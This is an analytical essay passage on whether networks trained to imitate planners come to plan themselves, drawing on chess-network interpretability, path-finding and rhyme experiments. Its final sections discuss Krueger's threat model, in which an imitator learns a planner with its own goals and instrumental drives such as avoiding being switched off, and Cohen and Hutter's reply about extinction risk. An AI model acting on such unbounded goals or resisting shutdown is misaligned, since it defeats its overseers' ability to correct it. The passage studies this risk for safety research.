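Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't reward compactness, so any bias toward compact solutions has to come from elsewhere.

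Gradient descent also improves a model gradually, and partial rules reduce the loss early. On the twenty streets, a model that has learned nothing about closures has a loss of about 0.69 per trip. If it learns to compare the main roads, its loss falls to 0.35, and each further pair it learns to compare halves the loss again. After five pairs, the loss is about 0.02, so the model has made 97% of the possible improvement without forecasting anything. Only the remaining 0.02 can push training toward a more exact rule.

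A planner that only adds up delays is also easy to reach in small steps, because each delay the network corrects improves its choices. A search through a street map is harder to reach. Suppose the courier avoids a street because it leads to a dead end five junctions later. A search that stops after four junctions misses the dead end, so it predicts this choice no better than no search. Gradient descent may still find the longer search if shorter searches improve the network's predictions on other trips, but training can fail to find a program even when a short one exists.

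### A fixed number of steps

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before each output, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A simple route search spreads outward from the starting point by one street per round. If a network with 60 layers completes one round in each layer, it can't find a route of 61 streets.

A network could use a faster method. It could work out the best connection between all pairs of junctions two streets apart, combine these into connections four streets long, then eight, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 streets, but the network would have to hold a travel time for every pair of junctions, or about a million travel times for a map with a thousand junctions. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes how training also shapes the computation at earlier words to be useful at later ones. This gives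 the network more space for its computation, but it doesn't add layers. Writing out intermediate results does let the network take more steps in sequence, because it reads its own text back in.

A network that answers at once therefore can't copy a long search step by step. It could search a few moves ahead and use learned estimates for the rest. Such a network would still contain a planner, because it would compare actions by their predicted outcomes. But it wouldn't plan as far ahead as the demonstrator, and it would make different mistakes.

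### The theorem about world models

A mathematical result supports part of the compactness argument. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Other people use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and notes that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

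The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the current state completely, is given a goal, and always responds the same way to the same goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the depot and then the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

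Under these assumptions, someone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an examiner offers the agent bets. Suppose a ferry leaves on time with probability 0.7, which the examiner doesn't know. The agent can press a left button, which wins if at most $k$ of its next 100 ferries leave on time, or a right button, which wins if more than $k$ do. The agent can't affect the ferries, so its best strategy is to press the button for the likelier result. A perfect agent presses the right button at $k = 50$ and the left at $k = 90$. It switches at $k = 70$, so the examiner estimates the probability as 70 in 100. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, and the bound allows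 for that.

For the ferry, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the truth. The error is at most 0.007 at depth 10,001, but at depth 2 the bound is 0.68, which is almost useless. The agent also need not know much about rare events. If the ferry sinks with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times that probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents different amounts of training and recovered a world model from each. The average error in these models fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

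The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, but an imitator usually samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly, provided that their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment. The estimates from agents that act randomly are less accurate. Cifuentes also requires competence at fewer goals than the original theorem does.

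### Why a world model is not yet a planner

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the agent's policy but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose the clerk extended the courier's lookup table to give the best action for every combination of goal and history. The examiner could offer this table the same bets and recover the ferry's probabilities from its answers. The table would then contain a world model in the theorem's sense, even though it would only look up answers. Because the theorem applies to every competent agent, it can't show whether a particular one plans.

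It does make the table's size matter more. A network that is too small to store the table but competent at enough goals must contain the information about effects, which is much of what a planner needs. It would still need some way to turn that information into choices. Richens and colleagues point out that people often handle new tasks with quick heuristics instead of deliberate planning.

Many imitators also don't meet the theorem's conditions. A clone of the courier takes the state of the roads as input but not a goal, and it is trained for only one purpose, while the theorem requires success at many goals. A language model comes closer, because a user can give it a goal in words. But imitation training rewards it for matching the people who wrote its data, including those who fail at their goals, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an imitator of poor planners contains an accurate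 world model.

Richens and colleagues also prove a contrasting result about agents that are competent only at goals they must reach on the next step. An observer can't recover any useful bound on the probabilities from such an agent, even if it acts optimally. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to succeed, so any individual probability could still be high or low.

This result does not exempt language models, even though they are trained to predict the next word. The theorem's short-sighted agent is trying to reach an outcome one step away, whereas a language model is predicting someone who may have looked much further ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game. The move is only one step away, but a model that considers how the game could continue has a better chance of predicting it.

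According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. People in these discussions often cite the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but to do so they have to interpret that set of responses as a model.

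### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

A separate argument starts from the difficulty of the imitator's task. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) in response to people who thought that a model trained on human text, such as OpenAI's GPTs, could never become more capable than the people who wrote the text. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet.

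Yudkowsky uses an example to show that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer of a line only has to pick two primes, such as 43 and 47, and multiply them to get 2,021, but a predictor reads 2,021 first and has to find the factors. For very large primes, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage it.

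Hashes are a second example. A hash function turns a text into a scrambled string and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who writes a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, only has to choose the texts and run the function. A predictor is given each hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text that follows.

Other text is hard to predict for more ordinary reasons. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news story depends on events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. People also spend hours revising text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of layers. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues on the same grounds that the ability of the smartest human author doesn't limit how capable a model can become.

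Yudkowsky also argues that a model trained to predict a person's errors need not be prone to them itself. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She can make those mistakes on stage without being as error-prone as the person she is playing. In his most extreme example, someone invents the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing them takes no skill, but giving "mongo" a 20% probability in advance would take an extraordinary understanding of the speaker.

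He concludes from these examples that predicting human text is harder than being a human, so training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. He also concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since their task is different and harder.

### How far the difficulty argument reaches

The examples establish the conclusion about difficulty, at least as a claim about what the task could reward, but they don't show that a real network will become that capable. One participant in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that networks with realistic sizes and amounts of data could ever predict that well. Another replied that Yudkowsky was only rebutting the claim that imitation limits capability, and that a system could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash.

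An imitator's extra abilities also need not include planning. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between dxu and habryka, dxu asks whether a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched what humans write. habryka expects the model to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memorising far more facts than any person and writing code much faster. A model could have both of these abilities and still plan poorly.

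The hash example also shows that a predictor may not adopt the writer's procedure, even when that procedure is simple. A trained predictor generating such a list could, like the original writer, choose a text privately, compute its hash, write the hash and then write the text. One commenter in the discussion argued that training would select against this method.

The reason is the logarithmic loss. Suppose a hash uses sixteen characters. A model that can't foresee the text does best by giving each character a probability of one in sixteen, for a loss of about 2.8 per character. If it instead chose its own text and gave 99% to the first character of that text's hash, it would usually be wrong, and its average loss on that character would be about 6.9. Training therefore favours the even spread. When the model then acts on its predictions, it writes a random hash followed by unrelated text,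 which the original writer never did.

Another participant objected that a model might still gain by computing hashes if it could predict the text. The objection holds when there are few possible texts. If the text is always "yes" or "no", the model can compute both hashes and divide its probability between them, and the first characters will usually reveal which one it is. The same procedure can therefore help or hurt a predictor, depending on how much it can predict in advance. The courier's roads are visible before she chooses, so a model that forecasts travel times can use its forecasts straight away.

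### Whether the predictor thinks like the demonstrator

Another participant in the same discussion objected to Yudkowsky's conclusion about how GPTs think. The objector agreed that human ability does not limit what GPTs can do, but denied that how a system will think can be inferred from the difficulty of its task. The objector argued that human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. On this view, people and GPTs differ in their data, internal structure and available resources, and these differences could lead them to think in similar ways or very different ones.

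The objector illustrated the point by offering another participant a million dollars to solve a famous open problem in mathematics within five minutes. The offer gave the participant a very hard task but didn't make them any better at mathematics.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPTs' task, not that the task is harder than every task one could attribute to a human brain. He was responding to people who thought imitation must stop at human ability. A later reader explained that the comparison was with a human's actual level of skill, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The same reader noted that chess and calculating the digits of pi are also harder than being human in that sense.

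This reply supports the conclusion about difficulty but not the one about thinking. A reviewer of the post pointed out that the case for GPTs thinking differently depends on whether their task is different, and that showing the task is harder adds little. The reviewer preferred an earlier post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which argues only that human capabilities don't set the limit.

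The objector's treatment of mistakes is more useful for deciding whether a good imitator must contain a planner. Suppose the courier always forgets to count roadworks when she compares the two bridges. The simplest way to predict this systematic error may be to make the same comparison without the roadworks, which means running something close to her own procedure. If she also takes a wrong turn at random on one trip in fifty, a model can't predict which trip, so the best it can do is give a wrong turn a 2% chance on each trip.

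Yudkowsky's actress also fits the first case. A model might have information showing that the southern bridge is faster today and still predict that the courier will go north because she hasn't heard about the roadworks. Its choice would be based on its estimate of her forecast rather than on its own best forecast. Such a model would use a planner to predict what she will do. This leaves open whose goals the planner would serve once the model acts, a question the AI researcher David Krueger addresses in a separate argument.

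Calling a system a predictor doesn't rule out a planner inside it either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the task that shapes a system from the computation the system performs. It compares language models with human brains, which some neuroscientists believe learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input, yet which also plan. Whether a particular network plans is an empirical question, as one participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post said about whether a network resembles human thought. Answering it means examining what the network computes.

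## What networks trained to copy planners have been found to compute

Chess engines are good demonstrators for this question because programmers wrote their decision procedure, so researchers who train a network on an engine's output know which computation to look for in the network. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, searches through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

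### Copying Stockfish without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning for each legal move in a position. The positions came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to evaluate each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates.

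The largest network had 270 million weights and did no search. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 99.8% for Stockfish at the same 50 milliseconds per move. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the score. In games against other programs, the network's rating was 2299 and Stockfish's was 2713.

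In positions the network was certain to win, several moves often had a predicted value near 100%, and it could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them because it had no record of the plan behind its earlier moves. For the Lichess games, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish pick the move in these positions.

This network only predicts how well each move will turn out, and a few lines of ordinary code compare the predictions and play the move with the highest one, so the network is not strictly an imitator. But Ruoss and colleagues also trained a pure clone, which learned to predict only the move Stockfish preferred. In a test with networks of 9 million weights, the clone solved 65.7% of the puzzles and the value predictor solved 83.3%. The researchers suspected that the clone did worse mainly because it gets one training example from each position (the best move) instead of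 one for every legal move, and a comparison on equal amounts of data largely supported this.

So a clone of a searching program can solve many hard puzzles without running a search. These experiments measured how well the networks played, and the only hint about how they computed their moves comes from varying the depth. With the number of weights held constant, networks with 2 layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with 4 layers solved 41%, and those with 8 layers solved 80%. Adding more layers made little difference. This pattern would make sense if the network spread the steps of a search over its layers, or if good pattern recognition in chess takes about eight layers.

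There is some evidence that another network trained on Stockfish's judgments did not rely on memorised openings, the simplest kind of stored response. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that the network had similar Lichess ratings in standard chess (1550) and in Chess960 (1571), where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. A network that relied on memorised openings should have done worse in Chess960. We still can't tell from this whether the network was looking ahead.

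### Looking inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the computation inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with a search. The search explores continuations from the current position, visiting promising moves more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone.

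That network imitates a planner. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on searches run by an earlier version of Leela. The target for each position was the share of visits each move had received, and the loss was the logarithmic loss used in behavioural cloning. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) likewise describes a later Leela network as one that "only imitates the recorded search statistics". But the same network also learned to predict who won each game, so information about results helped shape the layers that choose its moves.

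Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is a blunder unless the rook move follows. If the network looks ahead, it should be using information about h4 while choosing the knight move.

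Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that the correct move no longer works. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but overwrite the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
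4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the choice depended on something stored at that square. The method is informative only if the change in step 2 is subtle, so Jenner and colleagues used changes that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a smaller, weaker network. They also kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, which left about 22,500 of the original 900,000.

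They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of that move. Overwriting the square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered, the largest fall in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

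This comes close to testing whether the agent would have chosen differently if it had predicted a different result. With the board unchanged, altering only part of the network's internal state about the future changes its move.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route the information takes between squares. Transformers move information through components called attention heads. In one head, a single number controls how much information passes from the landing square of the next move to the landing square of the current one. There are about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads pass information between squares that a particular piece could move between. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of h4 and its counterparts, which should hide what the piece would attack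 from there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Patching shows that activations matter but not what they represent, so Jenner and colleagues also used probing, in which a small separate model is trained to predict a particular fact from the activations. Their probe predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. To check whether the probe was working out the answer by itself, they trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it reached only 15%. A network can contain information that it never uses, so probing alone would not show that Leela looks ahead. The case for look-ahead is strong because patching and probing agree about the same squares.

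These results don't establish that Leela contains a full planner. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They also selected difficult tactical positions in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed the question of comparison and also looked for signs of later moves. Jenner and colleagues had studied the third move, counting each side's turn as one move. Cruz found signs of the fifth and seventh. The seventh seems to be near the limit, since a probe could predict it only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one.

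Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave about equal probability. Overwriting the square where the follow-up to one of these moves would land often raised the probability of the other. Some of this is automatic, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering one raises the other. But the result still shows that Leela's support for each first move depended on what would come after it. An agent that scores each action by its predicted continuation and favours the action with the highest score is doing most of what a planner does.

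The mechanism also varies with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move, and it matters more when checkmate is near. Another head matters more in long lines without checkmate. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may not be clearly separate here, because Leela seems to have learned several specialised pieces of look-ahead that apply to recurring patterns of moves, whereas a search program runs the same procedure on every position.

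*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks Leela's computation down into sparse components that are easier to interpret. The paper reports that Leela reasons in parallel, which fits the design of the part of the network that outputs its move probabilities.

### Look-ahead that the final layers override

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at a middle layer but not at the last. They repeated the patching and probing on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found look-ahead. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with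 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they shifted the activations in one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and to fail 129 that it had solved.

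On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. A perfect imitator of this search would therefore have played that move almost every time. The positions had most likely never come up in training, where a preference for safety was usually right. The final layers do improve play overall, since removing the last one lowered the network's rating in an internal tournament from 2268 to 1670.

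This matters for any argument that an imitator containing a planner is a consequentialist agent. In these positions, the network had computed the winning continuation and had information about its later moves, yet a learned preference for safety determined which move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one network and don't know exactly how it implements this preference, but their result shows that a network can contain look-ahead without acting on it.

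### A shortcut on star-shaped maps

In chess, imitation training produced some look-ahead. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a much simpler planning task on which imitation training fails. Suppose five roads leave a depot and each passes through nine villages, with no junctions after the depot. A model receives a shuffled list of the 45 links between neighbouring places and the name of the village at the end of one road. It must list the nine villages on that road in order from the depot. The names and links are new each time.

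Only the choice of the first village requires looking ahead, because only one of the five roads leads to the goal. An easy way to find that road is to start at the goal and trace the links backwards. After that choice, each village has only one onward link, so the model can complete the route without reference to the goal.

During training, the model predicts each village after seeing the correct villages before it. It can therefore get eight of the nine right by looking up the previous village in the list of links and copying the village it leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. A model that guesses evenly among the 45 villages has a total loss of about 34.3 per route. The cheat reduces this to $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and so achieves 95% of the possible improvement.

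The remaining 5% is hard to learn because the cheat removes the easier lessons that lead up to it. Without the cheat, a model could learn to predict the eighth village by tracing one link back from the goal, then the seventh by tracing two, and so on to the first. Once the cheat predicts the second through eighth villages, gradient descent no longer trains the model on these intermediate steps. Only the first village is left, and predicting it requires learning all eight backward steps at once. As with the courier's distant dead end, a shorter search doesn't improve the prediction.

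When such a model acts on its own predictions, it picks a road at random and then follows it without error, usually to the wrong village. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited data wouldn't remove the problem, because the cheat works for the easy steps in every example. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found that during training, models learned the later steps of the path through the cheat, while their accuracy on the first real choice stayed at chance on new maps. That accuracy rose on the training maps because the models were memorising the answers.

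The demonstrator in this task is a planner with perfect records, and the imitator copies everything except the one choice that required planning. The imitator's predictions are right more than 90% of the time when checked village by village, as in training.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again finds chance-level performance when each example comes with a new map. But it also reports success when the model memorizes one fixed map in its weights during training and then has to find routes to end points for which it has seen no routes. Nobody yet has a full explanation for this.

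*Spectral Journey* (2025) trained small transformers to predict shortest paths, then looked inside them for the algorithm. It found evidence of an approximate spectral method, which works from numbers that summarise the shape of the whole map. A more familiar method, searching outward from the starting point, would give many of the same answers, so a network's success at finding paths doesn't show that it uses the familiar one.

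### Orbits without forces

A planner needs a world model, but a network can learn to predict accurately without learning the expected one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

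Newton's law of gravitation generated all of these orbits, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned it. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented forces should have needed few examples, but this one's predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and none was close to Newton's. Three didn't involve the distance between the planet and the sun. The same procedure recovered the correct law when the model had direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

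Networks trained on the board game Othello produced a similar result. Their top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

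*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit result depends on how the network is designed. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers, on a simplified version of the task, and varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw the last two positions, a probe could recover the gravitational force from the activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). When it saw a hundred, a probe recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

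The network with the long history fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. It predicted more accurately than the network that computed forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training that selects for accurate prediction would therefore favour curve fitting. But the ellipse only predicts where an undisturbed planet will go, and a planner deciding how to fire a rocket needs to know how a push would change the path.

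These experiments bear on planning only indirectly, because planets aren't agents and the networks had no actions to compare. They don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that succeed at many goals. But they do undermine the looser claim that any network that predicts a system well must have learned the mechanism that drives it.

### Rhymes in language models

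For language models, most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes two ways a model could rhyme the second line. It could improvise, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end, or it could pick a candidate word before starting the line and write the line to lead up to it.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported planning of this kind in the company's assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that represent a recognisable concept. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of the first line, six tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote "rabbit". But Anthropic did not train this model by prediction alone, so we can't tell from this result which stage of training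 produced the planning.

Several groups have since looked for the same thing in models whose weights are public. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model: one trained only to predict text, and one trained further to follow instructions. It found no planning in the couplet. The model seemed to improvise, combining cues about sound and theme late in the line to select the rhyme.

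In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if it had a feature that represented the planned word and influenced both that word and the words leading up to it. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has yet to write. Some of the models met this standard, and the ability grew with size, but even the 14-billion-weight model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

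*What's the plan?* (2026) found weak signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested. Its measures of planning rose with model size and with instruction tuning, so some of the planning in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku may come from training after pretraining.

Research on rhyming also shows that probing can suggest planning that patching does not confirm. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied both methods to models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line until they had to produce the rhyme.

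Attempts to replicate Anthropic's specific finding conflict. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) claims an independent replication on open models. Five months later, *Planning or Improvisation?* tested seven combinations of a model and a feature-extraction tool, and the line break did not affect the rhyme in any of them. When the experimenters injected a different rhyme word while the model was composing the line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines. It was the opening word in 1,540 of them, and the rhyme at the end never changed to match. Ma and Rui's results suggest that the studies may conflict because some models store a plan at the line break and others don't. The tools may also be responsible, since *Planning or Improvisation?* found that the size of the effects depended more on the tool than on the model.

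### Which tasks went with look-ahead

Leela's training differs most clearly from the star-shaped maps in how much a model can get right without foresight. Each of Leela's training examples is a complete decision, and the input contains none of the later moves. On the maps, the model sees the route one village at a time during training and can copy most of it. The orbit results loosely fit this pattern too, because networks could fit a curve to a long record of past positions but not to a short one. Networks may tend to learn look-ahead, or an underlying mechanism, when no easier way of using their input predicts nearly as well.

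Varied data was not enough to produce planning. If the argument from compactness is right, we should expect planning where there are too many situations to memorise. Chess fits this, since nearly every game reaches new positions. But the models given star-shaped maps failed when the map was new in every example and succeeded when it stayed the same.

Larger models showed more planning in the rhyme experiments, but even they planned only a few words ahead. It isn't clear that extra size helps with the maps, because a larger network can use the same shortcut.

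Little more can be said, because almost everything known about look-ahead in a copy of a planner comes from one version of Leela's network, which Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all studied. Its designers built in some knowledge of chess, namely which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. The network also learned from the full spread of the search's visits and from the results of games, not only from the planner's chosen moves. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss's network has a similar design and strength and so might look ahead too, but none of these studies applied patching or probing to a network trained only on a planner's chosen moves.

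The language models are even harder to interpret, because nobody recorded whether the poets in their training data planned their rhymes. A better test would be to train networks of the same kind on different sets of choices, ranging from those a shortcut can almost fully predict to those it can't, and then use the same methods to look for a planner in each network.

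## Whose goals a planner inside an imitator would serve

A planner ranks outcomes by some goal, so if an imitator contains a planner, we can ask where its goal came from. In the earlier example, the model has a report of roadworks on the north bridge, but the courier hasn't heard about them. How the model uses the report depends on its planner's goal.

The model might plan only in order to predict the courier, and so go north because it predicts she will. Its calculation includes the goal of arriving early, but that goal is hers, and the model uses it as a fact about her, like her working hours.

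The model might also plan its own thinking. A network can't calculate everything before it answers, so it may choose the calculations most likely to improve its prediction. For example, it might check whether the courier had her radio on before it estimates the traffic on the south bridge. This planning serves accurate prediction, and the model still goes north.

The model might instead plan toward an end of its own, one that stays the same when the demonstrator's changes. If that end were early arrival, the model would use the report and go south. If the courier later came to prefer the scenic route, a model that predicted her would switch to it once it had evidence of the change, but a model with its own end would keep choosing the quicker bridge.

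All of these models produce the same choice on ordinary days, when the courier has all the information the model has. Arguments that imitation is dangerous often move from planning used to predict someone to planning for the system's own goals, and that step needs the most scrutiny.

### Goals that come from the user

Christiano's *Implicit consequentialism* (2016) gives the simplest argument that imitation adds no goals. He imagines a machine that always acts as its user would instruct. Such a machine is consequentialist whenever its user is. But building it adds no new goal to the world, because the user does the reasoning about goals and the machine only amplifies it. The developer never specifies the machine's goals, so there is no risk of the developer specifying them wrongly.

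Christiano calls this the best case for such designs, but adds that the system "may be optimizing internally" and that training has optimised the system itself. He hopes all of this optimisation will reflect the user's preferences. He also notes that the user's reasoning is imperfect and that people may want AI to do things they can't do themselves.

The argument is most convincing when the user is present and giving instructions. A trained imitator has to act when she is absent, so it needs an internal substitute for her reasoning. If that substitute is a planner, it contains a representation of her goals, and training can produce an inaccurate one even though nobody wrote it down. Christiano's machine avoids this problem only because he stipulates that it does exactly what she would say.

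### A planner copied with a mistake

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that small mistakes of this kind could be dangerous. His argument has three steps:

1. Train a flexible model that favours simple explanations to imitate human decisions. It should learn a good approximation of the process that produces those decisions, and that process involves planning.
2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
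3. Imitation might therefore produce an AI with an unaligned planning process, one whose goals differ from what people want. Such an AI would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with many ends, such as gathering resources or staying switched on. Krueger adds that the demonstrator need not be human, provided that planning over a long horizon is a good model of how it decides.

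His example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, imitated by an AI that infers the same planning without the limit. Suppose the courier looks five working days ahead and picks the action $a$ with the highest total

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} m_t(a)$$

where $m_t(a)$ is the number of minutes she expects the action to save on day $t$, and $H = 5$. She could queue for an hour to get a permit for a faster crossing, which would then save her two minutes a day. Over five days that is 10 minutes gained for 60 lost, so she doesn't queue. A copy without the limit $H$ would queue, because it comes out ahead after 30 days. On ordinary choices between the two bridges, the courier and the copy agree.

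Queueing for a permit is harmless, but a planner with no time horizon would accept almost any one-time loss for a small permanent gain. It would also lose far more by being switched off than a planner that counts only the next five days. Krueger mentions a similar mistake about utility, where a person cares about an outcome only up to some limit but the AI learns to want ever more of it. For example, the courier might not care about arriving more than fifteen minutes early, while her imitator values every extra minute.

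Krueger gives three reasons the problem might be less serious. The demonstrator may rely on context that the model lacks, so the model may learn a solution that looks very different from her planning. Mistakes may be fairly harmless if the approximation is good enough. Developers could also restrict the kinds of model they train to prevent solutions that resemble planning. He says he is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

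The missing context is the least reassuring of these. A model with no access to the courier's radio might not learn to plan, but it might also learn to plan for a goal that happens to explain her choices without taking the radio into account.

### The case that imitators won't cause extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to Krueger and several other writers. They first argue that an advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and that a system that took total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and a colleague had already given a formal bound on how likely an imitator is to cause events that would have been unlikely under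 the demonstrator.

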